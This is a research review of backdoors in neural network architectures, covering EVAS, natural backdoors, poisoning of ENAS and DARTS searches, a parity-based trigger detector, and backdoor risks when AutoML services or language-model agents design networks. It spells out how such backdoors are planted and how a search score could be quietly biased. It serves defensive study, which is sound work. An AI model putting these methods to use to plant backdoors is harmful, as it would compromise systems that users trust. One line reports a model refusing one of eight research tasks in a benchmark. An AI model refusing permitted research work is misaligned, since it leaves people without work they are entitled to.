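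They found 315 natural backdoors, while the best of three existing scanners found 65. The comparison favours their method because the scanners found only patches, while their own detectors also covered filters and other whole-image changes. One of the patches covered 0.9% of the image, or about 22×22 pixels out of 224×224, and made a standard VGG16 network assign 93.8% of the ImageNet validation images to the target class. A planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6%.

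Tao and colleagues say a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate and a single transformation pushes most images into the target class without changing what a person sees in them. A trigger generator counts as a single transformation, even though its output varies from image to image. The EVAS cell may well meet this definition, but so did all 56 downloaded models, so the definition doesn't distinguish the cell from them.

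They also tested input-aware triggers, the kind that EVAS uses, on 20 ordinary CIFAR-10 models. Grouping their results by family gives:

| Family | Models | Mean ASR | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 75.4% | 66.6–82.1% |
| ResNet | 5 | 51.5% | 44.6–57.6% |
| Others | 9 | 49.4% | 37.5–66.4% |

The EVAS cell's 81.5% is near the top of this range, just below the 82.1% that one VGG13 network reached. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different settings and Tao and colleagues report the highest rate among several target classes. For ResNet18, which both studies tested, Tao and colleagues found 50.0% and Pang and colleagues found 59.7%.

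These figures support part of the argument for EVAS by suggesting that architecture makes a big difference to how well input-aware triggers work. The gap between the VGG and ResNet averages is 24 points, about the same as the 22 points between the EVAS cell and ResNet18. But VGG has been a standard design for a decade, and nobody would say it contains a backdoor. VGG also has no skip connections, which is evidence against skip connections as a general explanation for this kind of vulnerability.

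### Data or architecture

Tao and colleagues think natural backdoors come mainly from the dataset. They made four triggers that each worked on three networks with different architectures, then tested them on five other networks trained on the same data. Most of the triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time. If networks with different architectures share a weakness, it most likely comes from something they all learned from the data, such as simple textures that happen to correlate with one class.

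However, this test was likely to favour the dataset. Tao and colleagues fitted each trigger to three architectures at once, which selected triggers that don't depend much on any one of them. Triggers fitted to a single family mostly worked better within that family. They also didn't use input-aware triggers in this test, although they suggest elsewhere that the success of these triggers may depend on the architecture.

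The two explanations are compatible. The dataset may determine which misleading features are available, while the architecture affects how strongly a network relies on them. The EVAS cell and ResNet18 were trained on the same images, so the dataset alone can't explain why the EVAS cell was more vulnerable.

TrojAI provides a little evidence against a large role for architecture. Reese and colleagues looked at clean models that at least half of the competing detection teams had wrongly flagged as backdoored. In one round, they compared these models' settings with those of other clean models and found no significant difference in architecture. But only six models had been flagged this way, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

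### Are natural backdoors as bad as planted ones?

Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones. Reese and colleagues disagree, based on tests of traffic-sign classifiers. They optimised small patches on clean and backdoored models, placing them on the sign as the planted triggers had been. Some of the patches on backdoored models rediscovered the planted trigger. The other patches gave similar results on both groups of models, and none succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

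Many of these classifiers had been trained to resist small changes to images, which may have made their natural weaknesses harder to exploit. Patches of random noise or showing an unfamiliar sign rarely worked at this size, so success depended heavily on the patch's content and not just on covering part of the sign.

How reliably an attack succeeds is therefore a rough way to tell a backdoored architecture from one that is only easier to attack, and by this measure the EVAS cell seems only easier to attack. Its attack success rate reached about 100% only after the attacker added a few poisoned images, which is an ordinary way to plant a backdoor.

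The defence STRIP protected only three of 20 ImageNet models against one type of natural backdoor, and another defence, Fine-Pruning, had almost no effect on patch triggers. Tao and colleagues explain that natural triggers use the same features as the network's normal work, so defences have nothing unusual to detect or remove. The EVAS paper presents its attack's resistance to these defences as a strength, but an ordinary weakness would resist them too.

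What did work was model hardening, which retrains a network on triggers that a program generates during training. Tao and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 model against patches, at a cost of 2 points of clean accuracy:

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.0% | 26.9% |
| Patch that moves and varies with the image | 75.4% | 11.5% |
| Input-aware | 21.0% | 9.6% |
| Half of another image | 100% | 100% |
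| Colour filter | 47.6% | 35.9% |

The input-aware attack's success rate fell to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, but it was already low in this model. Hardening against one kind of trigger was much less effective against triggers that change the image differently. Nobody seems to have tried this hardening on the EVAS cell.

### Input-aware triggers and adversarial examples

EVAS takes its trigger generator from an earlier backdoor attack. In that attack, the attacker plants the backdoor by training the generator and the classifier together, so that the classifier learns to respond to the generator's patterns. EVAS instead trains the classifier only on clean images. The resulting attack is very close to a known way of producing adversarial examples, in which an attacker trains a network to make small changes that fool a fixed classifier.

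The main difference is in how much of the image the attacker may change. A typical adversarial example can alter every pixel, but only slightly. Eight steps on a scale of 0 to 255 is a common limit for CIFAR-10. Input-aware triggers normally alter only a few pixels, but can change those completely. One way to compare them is the Euclidean size of the change, the square root of the sum of all the squared differences, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1:

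| Permitted change to a 32×32 colour image | Largest possible size |
|---|---|
| Every value by up to 8/255 | 1.7 |
| 5% of pixels (51), without limit | 12.4 |
| Every pixel, without limit | 55.4 |

The stamping formula in the EVAS paper allows the last of these, because a mask of all ones replaces the whole image. The original attack limited the mask's size. Pang and colleagues may have kept that limit, but they don't list one among their settings.

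A high attack success rate (ASR) is very weak evidence of a backdoor if there is no limit on how much the trigger can change the image. A generator could draw the target class over the original image, and a good classifier would be right to label the result as that class. Tao and colleagues' half-image triggers come close to this, since they replace half of each image with part of an image from another class. They succeeded 99.95% of the time on average across the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

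Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, make the same point with a simple mathematical model. It has two classes of data points, each scattered around its own average. For a classifier trained on clean data, the ASR is

$$\text{ASR} = \Phi(-S - a\rho)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. $S$ is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to either average, and $a$ is the size of the trigger, both measured in units of the scatter. The direction $\rho$ is a cosine, equal to −1 if the trigger points straight at the target class and 0 if it points sideways.

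Suppose $S = 2$, which gives a clean accuracy of 97.7%, and $a = 4$. A sideways trigger then succeeds 2.3% of the time, the same as the ordinary error rate. A trigger 60 degrees off the direction of the target class ($\rho = -0.5$) succeeds 50% of the time. One aimed straight at the target succeeds 97.7% of the time, because it moves each point by the distance between the two averages. Seddik and Seddik write that "this is not a backdoor" when a clean classifier already responds to the trigger, and they reserve the term for a response that poisoning creates.

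By that standard, EVAS isn't a backdoor attack unless the attacker also poisons the data. But the standard comes from work on data poisoning with a fixed architecture, which didn't consider attackers who choose the architecture. A trigger detector like the checkerboard one also responds to its trigger after clean training, and it would be odd not to call it a backdoor. The better test is whether the response comes from what the network learned about its task or from a part of the architecture unrelated to the task.

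Protecting a network against adversarial examples only partly protects it against triggers, because the permitted changes are so different. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks trained to resist small changes. Only the most strongly protected one required a patch larger than their size limit, and its clean accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for a normal network.

### How the 2025 survey describes EVAS

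The survey by Childress and colleagues describes EVAS as much more like the checkerboard detector than the evidence supports. It says that EVAS has a dormant subgraph that activates on "a specific trigger pattern" and that a "hard-wired branch" survives retraining. But EVAS has no single trigger pattern, because the generator makes a different one for each image, and the cell has no separate branch that stays inactive on clean images.

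The survey also lists three ways to plant a backdoor through AutoML and cites only the EVAS work as evidence for all of them, but EVAS doesn't add malicious modules to the search space, which is one of the three. The survey is also unreliable on TrojAI. It says a 2024 round of the programme turned to backdoors in network structure, whereas the final report by Reese and colleagues says the programme concentrated on backdoors in the weights.

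These errors suggest the wrong defence. A reader who trusted the survey would check a searched architecture for a suspicious branch, find none and conclude that the architecture was safe.

### Tests that would decide

The most useful experiment would let every architecture's trigger generator change the same share of the pixels, such as 2%, 5% and 10%, and report how the ASR grows with that share. A standard adversarial attack on the same networks would provide a baseline. If the EVAS cell had a higher ASR than the other architectures by a similar margin under both attacks, it would simply be easier to fool. If its ASR were higher only with generated triggers, that would suggest a more specific weakness.

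A fixed trigger would be stronger evidence of a detector. Researchers could train copies of the EVAS cell on different datasets and look for one patch that works on all of them but not on other architectures. The copies would share only the layout, so such a patch would be hard to explain without a detector in the layout. Failing to find one would be less conclusive, since a mechanism might respond only to triggers that vary with the image. Researchers could check for that by keeping the trigger generator fixed while changing the dataset and measuring how far it reduces accuracy. Pang and colleagues trained a new generator for each dataset, so they didn't test this.

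All of these comparisons require training each architecture several times. Two downloaded copies of VGG11 differed by 11 points in Tao and colleagues' input-aware test, although different training settings may explain some of that. If the ASR has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the difference between two architectures trained once each has a standard error of about 7 points, which is more than the EVAS cell's 5-point lead over ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 after retraining. Ten runs each would reduce this to about 2.2 points. The runs should also vary the training settings, because Tao and colleagues found that a smaller batch size alone made existing triggers about 20% less successful.

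Testing many architectures would show whether EVAS finds a separate kind of network or the most vulnerable end of a continuous range. The test would need cells from perhaps 20 independent searches, along with random cells of similar accuracy and size. The 32 variants of the EVAS cell give a faint hint of a separate kind, since the two most vulnerable had ASRs of 87.1% and 79.7% and the next had 69.9%. But two cells, each with a single reported result, are too few to establish a pattern.

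Model hardening could also help separate the two readings. If retraining the EVAS cell on generic patches brought its ASR down to that of a hardened ResNet18, the extra vulnerability would depend on what the network had learned. The checkerboard detector should still work after the same retraining, as long as the patches didn't include its trigger.

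## Tampering with a search that someone else runs

An attacker can interfere with another person's architecture search by changing the available operations, the data used to score candidates, or the score itself. Researchers have shown that harmful operations can ruin a search and bad data can make it pointless, but these attacks only reduce the accuracy of the resulting network. Nobody appears to have tampered with someone else's search to make it return an architecture that contains a trigger detector or is easier to backdoor, since in EVAS the attacker runs the search.

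A victim is likely to notice lost accuracy, because the search is supposed to improve accuracy. An attacker who wants the victim to deploy the network has to keep its accuracy close to that of the alternatives, so an attack that ruins a search is little evidence of how hard it is to plant a trigger through one.

### Adding bad operations

*Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search* (Wu, Saxena and Jain, 2021) introduced search-space poisoning and tested it on ENAS, a search method based on reinforcement learning. In ENAS, a small controller network picks an operation for each layer of a candidate network and receives the candidate's validation accuracy as its reward. The candidates share weights, and ENAS alternates between training those weights and training the controller.

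Adding one useless operation has little effect, because the controller learns to avoid it. Wu, Saxena and Jain therefore added many copies, each of which counts as a separate option. With $n$ ordinary operations and $q$ copies of a bad one, a controller that hasn't learned anything yet picks a bad operation with probability

$$P(\text{bad}) = \frac{q}{n + q}$$

Their ratios imply $n = 6$ ordinary operations, although they list only five. Six copies then make half of the picks bad, and 300 copies make 98% bad. The candidates have twelve layers, so even with six copies, only one random candidate in 4,096 avoids the bad operation.

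This doesn't explain why the controller keeps choosing bad operations after hundreds of epochs of training. Wu, Saxena and Jain attribute it to weight sharing. A convolution that often sits next to a useless layer trains poorly, so it looks worse than it is and the controller receives misleading rewards. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by running a search without weight sharing.

The settings published with a follow-up paper, Saxena, Wu and Jain (2021), in *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search*, suggest a simpler reason. They include a constant of 1.5, which ENAS programs normally use to keep the controller's score for each option between −1.5 and 1.5. If it works that way here, no option can be more than $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely as another. Even a perfectly trained controller facing 300 bad copies would then pick one of them for at least

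$$\frac{300}{300 + 6 \times 20.1} \approx 71\%$$

of the layers. With six copies the minimum is about 5%. The limit helps the controller keep exploring, but it also prevents the controller from ignoring a large number of bad options.

The follow-up paper repeats the experiment with four bad operations. The identity operation passes data on unchanged. The noise layer adds large random numbers. Dropout normally sets a random share of values to zero during training, but here it sets them all to zero. A transposed convolution roughly reverses the effect of an ordinary one. The table gives the test error on CIFAR-10 after 300 epochs, averaged over three runs. The error without poisoning was 25.3%.

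| Operation added | 6 copies | 36 copies | 120 copies | 300 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 30.9% | 41.3% | 52.4% | 68.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 46.7% | 73.8% | 84.4% | 85.5% |
| Dropout of all values | 37.6% | 51.9% | 71.2% | 84.3% |
| Transposed convolution (two sizes) | 22.4% | 37.2% | 63.9% | 64.1% |

Adding six transposed convolutions seems to have reduced the error, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The overall trend is clear, but Saxena and colleagues call 300 additions unreasonable. An engineer who looked at the list of operations would almost certainly notice 50 bad entries for every good one.

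### The attack with two operations

Saxena and colleagues then reduced the additions to two: a dropout layer that erases everything and a "stretched" convolution. The test error rose from 19.8% to 90.0%. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's data, and two extra entries are much easier to overlook than 300. But guessing among ten classes also gives a 90% error, so anyone who tested the network would know something was wrong.

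The result probably comes from a breakdown in training, not from the controller learning to choose bad operations. Six copies of the dropout layer alone gave an error of 37.6%, and six copies of the stretched convolution alone gave 42.9%. One copy of each did far more damage, which would be strange if the controller's choices were the only cause.

The stretched convolution isn't especially destructive either. It reads a 3×3 grid of points spaced 50 pixels apart, but CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so eight of the nine points always fall outside the image. The operation therefore works like an ordinary 1×1 convolution.

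The error of exactly 90.00% that Saxena and colleagues report also suggests that the network gives the same answer for every image, since the CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each class. They had expected the dropout layer to produce zeros or "not a number" values, which a computer returns for undefined calculations such as zero divided by zero. Such values spread to everything calculated from them, so one broken candidate could ruin all the others through the weights they share.

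The unpoisoned networks were poor too. Their 19.8% error is about seven times that of the best DARTS cell, and the same paper also reports 25.3% for what looks like the same unpoisoned search. The published settings cover only the search, so the errors may have been measured using the shared weights, without the usual retraining of the chosen architecture. If so, the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage would remain after retraining. A network with a few identity layers might then do reasonably well.

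### What a hidden trigger would require

An attacker who wants to plant a trigger through the search space would need an operation that works about as well as a standard one on clean images. The controller would then not learn to avoid it, and the attacker wouldn't need hundreds of copies. Suppose the attacker adds one such operation to the five in the NATS-Bench space and the search picks it as often as the others. With six connections per cell, the chance that a cell contains it is $1 - (5/6)^6$, or about 67%.

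It is hard to make the operation recognise a trigger, because learned weights transform the image before it reaches any cell. The checkerboard detector avoids this problem because it connects directly to the input image. An attacker could write an operation that fetches the image from elsewhere in the program, but the code would look odd to anyone who read it. No one seems to have built or tested such an operation.

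### Poisoning the data used for scoring

Many people collect training images from the internet, so an attacker may find it easier to influence the data than the program. Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, tested four search methods against four kinds of data poisoning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including one designed for architecture search. Accuracy fell only slightly, even when the attacker could poison a lot of the data.

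However, some search methods offer only a few percentage points of extra accuracy, and Coalson and colleagues found that poisoning can remove much of that gain. Methods that train networks to score them were the least robust. Training-free methods were the most robust, but the architectures they found performed about as well as random ones, so there was little gain to lose. Searches could also find better architectures using data from a different task, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST. This may help explain the robustness, since a search that works with unrelated images probably doesn't depend closely on the details of its data.

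An earlier version of the paper, Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024), covers DARTS alone and explains how the specialised attack works. To find out how much harm a search could do, the researchers made DARTS look for the architecture with the highest loss. After normal training on CIFAR-10, the resulting architectures averaged 93.5% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for the ordinary search and 96.9% for architectures drawn at random.

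The reversed search replaced nearly all the convolutions with pooling, which can't learn new features, yet performance dropped by less than 4 points. A data poisoner can only push the search towards architectures already in the search space, and nearly all those in the DARTS space seem to work fairly well. Search-space poisoning can do more damage because it adds worse options.

The attacker then tries to push an ordinary search towards cells with few convolutions. DARTS raises an operation's score $\alpha_o$ when the gradient for it is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive. Coalson and colleagues therefore altered images to minimise

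$$\sum_{o \,\notin\, \text{conv}} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_o} \;-\; \sum_{o \,\in\, \text{conv}} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_o}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary classification loss and the sums run over all connections. A low value means that the image favours pooling and skip connections over convolutions. Each pixel could change only slightly and the labels stayed correct, so a person checking the data would be unlikely to notice. The researchers fitted the changes to either one supernet or six supernets at different stages of training, and compared them with random noise and random wrong labels. They used the poisoned data only for the search and trained the chosen architectures on clean data, so any loss must come from the architecture.

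| Change to the search data | 1% of images | 5% of images | 10% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to six supernets | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Random noise | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| Random wrong labels | 97.1% | 96.2% | 96.4% |

The specialised attack did no better than random noise, and neither made a meaningful difference. Wrong labels were more effective. With 5% of the labels changed, accuracy was 0.7 points below that of random architectures, so the victim would have done better to pick an architecture at random. Still, a drop of 1 point from the normal result wouldn't alarm most people. The figures are averages of five runs, and results varied more with 5% or 10% wrong labels, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

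### Why the search resists

Coalson and colleagues think the attack fails partly because it works against the aim of the search. Convolutions reduce the loss, so the clean images keep raising the convolutions' scores. Suppose every clean image raises a score by one unit and every poisoned image lowers it by one. With 10% of the images poisoned, the score still rises by an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units per image. Each poisoned image would have to lower the score by nine units to cancel the effect of the clean ones.

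The other likely reason is that the attacker fits the changes to supernets whose weights differ from those of the victim's supernet. Random choices during the search, such as how the program crops and flips images, add to the mismatch. Wrong labels avoid both problems because they don't need to be fitted to any network and work by making the task less certain.

An attacker who wanted a backdoor-prone architecture might face less of a conflict, because such an architecture can be nearly as accurate as a safer one. In tests by Pang and colleagues, one close relative of the EVAS cell was just as accurate but had a much lower attack success rate (ASR). Accuracy on clean images would hardly distinguish the two cells, so a little tampering might decide which one the search picks. But the attacker would need much finer control over the result than Coalson and colleagues achieved, and would still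 have to make the changes work on a supernet with unknown weights.

Wrong labels may also affect vulnerability by accident. The worst architecture that DARTS found with wrong labels had one convolution and skip connections everywhere else. Skip connections may make networks easier to attack, though the evidence is mixed. Measuring the ASR of these architectures would be an easy way to test whether poor data makes a search return more vulnerable ones, but neither version of the paper reports this measurement.

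### A backdoor in a supernet

Poisoned data can plant a backdoor in a supernet's weights. In 2025, researchers described a backdoor that works in only some of the networks a supernet contains. A defender sampling the supernet's networks had to test 66 on average to find the backdoor, and up to 250 when the attack was narrowly targeted.

This is the closest published attack to a search that delivers a backdoor, but the trigger depends on trained weights rather than the architecture. Training an architecture from the supernet from scratch on clean data should therefore remove the backdoor. The attack threatens people who use a network from the supernet with the weights it already has.

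### Changing the score

In their survey, Childress and colleagues list three ways of planting a backdoor through AutoML, which the table below covers, and cite only the EVAS work for them. They also mention an attack called "DarkNAS", but it isn't independent evidence, because the citations for it are two versions of the EVAS paper. They leave out the work on poisoning ENAS and DARTS.

| Category in the survey | What the attacker does | Closest demonstration |
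|---|---|---|
| Malicious reward shaping | Changes the score to favour designs that suit a backdoor | EVAS, where the attacker runs the whole search |
| Poisoned search space | Adds building blocks that contain hidden triggers | The ENAS attacks, which only reduce accuracy |
| Injected sub-block shortcuts | Adds a block with a conditional shortcut to every candidate | Hand-built trigger detectors, added without a search |

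Reward shaping is the most plausible of these, because EVAS has already shown that a search can use vulnerability as its score. To tamper with someone else's search, the attacker would have to keep accuracy in the score and add a small bonus:

$$s(a) = \text{accuracy}(a) + \lambda \, v(a)$$

where $v(a)$ is an estimate of how vulnerable architecture $a$ is and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus.

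The published EVAS results suggest how small the bonus could be. The EVAS cell had a clean accuracy of 94.3% and an ASR of 87.1%, while a close relative had 94.4% and 57.2%. A search without the bonus would rank the relative slightly higher. Setting $\lambda = 0.01$ reverses the order, because the EVAS cell then scores 94.3 + 0.87 = 95.2 and the relative scores 94.4 + 0.57 = 95.0. The victim would lose about a tenth of a point of accuracy, too little to notice.

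This example assumes that the attacker knows each candidate's ASR. Measuring that would take so much computing time that the victim would probably notice. Computing the EVAS score takes much less, but the score is only loosely related to ASR, so an attacker who used it would need a larger bonus and would sometimes favour the wrong cell. The attacker also needs permission to change the search program. Someone with that access could skip the scoring and have the program return an architecture chosen in advance, which may be why nobody has demonstrated the subtler attack.

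If compromised software injects the same shortcut block into every candidate, the search can't avoid the block whichever candidate it picks, and comparisons between candidates look normal. Hand-built detectors show that such a block can work in a finished network. Nobody appears to have put one into an AutoML system and checked whether it still worked after the search and the final training.

### A modified network that might enter a search

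Ma and colleagues come closest to describing that scenario. They describe how a victim might receive their trigger detector by running an architecture search that combines parts of many existing models, one of which contains the detector. The user can't inspect every model closely, so the detector may end up in the final network. But Ma and colleagues didn't run a search, and all their experiments use a ResNet-18 that they modified by hand.

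Their detector reads the original image through an extra connection, multiplies each pixel value (scaled from 0 to 1) by 10,000, drops the decimals and counts how many of the results are even. To make the trigger, the attacker changes pixels by at most one step out of 255 so that nearly all the results become even. For example, a pixel value of 52 gives 2,039, which is odd, but 51 gives exactly 2,000. The change is invisible to a person. If $N$ is the number of even results, the detector adds

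$$A = e^{\alpha (N - \beta)}$$

to the signals just before the final layer, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Suppose an image has 1,000 values, $\beta$ is 900 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. An ordinary image has about 500 even results, which makes $A$ practically zero. An altered image with 980 gives $A \approx 3{,}000$, enough to overwhelm the other signals.

The attack seems to have worked almost every time on CIFAR-10. The modified network was 81% accurate on clean images. When Ma and colleagues added the trigger to all the images in one class, its accuracy fell to 73%. With five classes, it fell to 41%. If every altered image were misclassified and the classes were equally easy, accuracy would have been 72.9% and 40.5%.

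Such a detector could plausibly get through a search. It adds almost nothing to the signals for clean images, so it wouldn't lower a candidate's score, and its formula has no weights for training to change. But it wouldn't raise the score either, so the search would include it only by chance or because it came attached to a useful part. It also needs a connection from the input image to the end of the network. A search that builds a cell from standard operations can't create one, and a search that reuses individual layers from an existing model might omit it.

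The trigger is fragile as well. Many image pipelines subtract an average from the pixel values and divide by a constant before the network receives them, and this changes which values are even. Ma and colleagues found a way around this but tested it only on CIFAR-10, and they report that it fails on simpler datasets such as MNIST. Resizing or compressing the image would probably destroy the pattern too. To show that architecture search is a practical route, someone would have to put the modified network among the models a search draws on, then measure how often the final network contains a working detector.

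## What the risk means for outsourced design and automated pipelines

An attack that works only through the architecture matters most to people who train networks themselves, on their own data, because a supplier of trained weights can hide an ordinary backdoor in the weights, which is easier and works at least as well. The table compares four ways of getting an architecture. The attacker in each row may be the supplier or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems.

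| Arrangement | What the attacker controls | Simpler attacks | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud AutoML service returns a trained model | Architecture, weights and training, plus a copy of the user's data | Poisoning the data or editing the weights | An ordinary backdoor works as well as an architectural one |
| A third party publishes an architecture that the user trains | The layout, and usually the code that defines it | Malicious code in the same files; backdoored weights, if the user accepts them | Hand-built trigger detectors survive retraining; EVAS had a large effect on one dataset and a small one on another |
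| The user runs search code and a search space written by others | The operations, the score and anything else the program does | Ordinary malware; returning an architecture chosen in advance | Published attacks only reduce accuracy |
| An AI agent writes the architecture as code | Some of what the agent reads, or the agent itself | Making the agent run malicious code, poison the data or edit the weights | Nobody seems to have measured the backdoor risk |

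### When the supplier trains the model

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their checkerboard detector with ordinary backdoors. They acted as a supplier who trains a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10 and hands over the finished model. They trained the network 50 times with each attack and, from the copies that scored at least 75% on clean images, kept the one that the trigger damaged most. A real attacker could select a model in the same way.

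| Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Data poisoning (BadNets) | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Editing the trained weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Checkerboard detector | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time, so poisoning the data did as much damage as the checkerboard detector. Poisoning also lets the attacker choose which wrong answer the network gives, which the detector does not allow. A vulnerable cell from EVAS would make even less sense for this supplier, because the attack on it works less often. The comparison covers only one small network, but it agrees with the 2021 results for attackers who could retrain the network.

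A malicious supplier has more reason to hide a backdoor in the architecture, rather than the weights, if the customer will change the weights afterwards. In another test by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, the supplier's model classified German traffic signs and the customer fine-tuned it on a smaller set of Belgian ones. Fine-tuning slowly removed a backdoor planted by data poisoning, and a single epoch removed one planted by editing the weights, but the trigger detector built into the architecture kept working. Many customers do fine-tune, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe starting from existing weights as the default in popular libraries such as Keras.

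A service could also return a backdoor-prone architecture by accident. That would help an outsider who poisoned the customer's training data, but the gap in the 2021 backdoor test was only about 2 percentage points. Some services don't search for new layouts. Microsoft's AutoML for images, for example, has offered a menu of known classifiers such as ResNet and vision transformers. Nobody seems to have published backdoor tests of the models that commercial services return today.

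### When the user does the training

Training from random weights removes ordinary backdoors from the weights, so a malicious supplier of an architecture has to attack another way. Users usually receive an architecture as a program, so the easiest attack is often malicious code that copies their data to the attacker or alters the weights after training. An attack through the architecture alone is therefore mainly a problem for careful users, who run the supplier's code in isolation or rewrite the network from a published description.

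Many users don't check architectures carefully. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that open-source projects define standard networks such as LeNet-5 and ResNet in several ways, some of which perform differently from the originals. They think the differences are innocent, but a malicious change could spread the same way.

A hand-built trigger detector works across datasets, and the attacker knows the trigger in advance. Its code looks odd to anyone who reads it closely, but many people might miss it. Childress and colleagues cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a subgraph that researchers had injected into a network. The EVAS attack is less reliable, but its cell contains nothing odd to notice, and the supplier can plausibly deny knowing about the vulnerability.

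Keeping the data in-house also makes EVAS harder to use. Pang and colleagues fitted their trigger generator to a network trained on the victim's dataset. An attacker can't do that if a company trains on private medical scans or photographs of its own products. The attacker could collect similar images, but nobody has measured how often the attack would then succeed. The EVAS results are therefore least informative for the users who have the most reason to worry about architecture-only attacks.

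A user who runs someone else's search program has to trust more code. The program has access to the training data and imports other packages, any of which an attacker might compromise. In December 2022, for instance, someone hijacked a dependency of PyTorch's nightly builds. An attacker with that access has little reason to use search-space poisoning, which so far has only made networks less accurate.

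### How language models now choose architectures

In much recent work on architecture search, a language model writes the network itself. The best-known academic example is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* to design linear attention layers. These are an alternative to the standard attention layers of language models that needs less computation, and the amount grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

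In ASI-Arch, a Researcher agent studies earlier results and writes a new layer as code, an Engineer agent trains and tests it, and an Analyzer agent writes up the results for the next round. The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat the baseline, an existing layer called DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at a larger size and selected 105 as the best. The project took about 20,000 GPU hours.

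The score for each design is

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{3}\big[\,\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\,\big]$$

where the two $\Delta$ terms are the improvements in loss and test results over DeltaNet, and $\sigma$ is a curve that squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. $J$ is a mark between 0 and 1 from another language model, which judges qualities such as elegance, efficiency and novelty. Raising $J$ by 0.3 adds 0.1 to the fitness regardless of how well the network performs. The influence of $J$ also grows during the search, because $\sigma$ flattens out as the designs improve.

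The system checks the code before training and stops runs with a suspiciously low loss. It also changes later words in a text to check that the signals for earlier words stay the same. If they change, the network is using text it is supposed to predict. These checks catch broken or cheating designs, but a trigger detector that stays inactive on ordinary text would probably pass all of them.

Later systems give agents more of the work. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) covers what appears to be the same architecture search and extends the approach to preparing training data and designing training algorithms. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used 16 agents running on GPT-6 Astra, each with a background in a different scientific field. One reviewer agent checked the mathematics and feasibility of each proposal, and another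 checked its novelty and research value. Another agent then wrote the code, and each training step had to take less than 1.2 times as long as the baseline's.

That team scored designs on language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieving information from a text. When it scored them on language modelling alone, the improvements carried over less consistently to the other tests. Neither score measured resistance to backdoors, and there is no reason to expect a search to improve it by chance.

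Commercial users have access to similar tools. AlphaEvolve, Google's agent for improving code, has been available to all Google Cloud customers since July 2026. Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, explains that customers supply a starting algorithm and their goals and receive human-readable code. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, give optimising the training architecture of a large AI model as an example of its intended use.

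According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service provides the language models, the database of candidate programs and the component that writes the prompts. The evaluator that scores the candidates is separate. If the customer runs the evaluator and trains the final network, someone who compromised the service could suggest a bad architecture, but it would have to pass the customer's tests. A backdoor-prone architecture with good accuracy would pass unless those tests included an attack.

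### How much of the research agents do

Agents now do a large share of research work at leading companies, though not all of it well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the tasks delegated by the company's researchers that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, but notes that researchers changed which tasks they delegated, which may explain part of the improvement.

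These averages hide big differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. The training-run figure matters more here because an agent that supervises training probably has access to the data and the weights, so someone who took control of it might not need to change the architecture to plant a backdoor.

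Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether models can choose good experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused one of the eight AI research tasks. On the other seven, the best human attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation on average as the model to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose results are quick to verify, so agents may do less well on vaguer problems.

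In that test, a separate agent wrote the code, and the model or person designing the experiments never saw it. Jaffe and Sherburn did this to separate judgement from programming skill. But a company that divided its work the same way would have nobody reading the architecture. Neither study measured whether agents notice security problems in the designs they produce.

### Are agent-written architectures easier to backdoor?

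No one appears to have measured how vulnerable agent-designed architectures are to backdoors, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Agent systems also score candidates early in training, which could favour vulnerable designs if the 2021 explanation is right. ASI-Arch, for example, trains its first candidates on one billion tokens (pieces of text) and its final designs on 15 billion.

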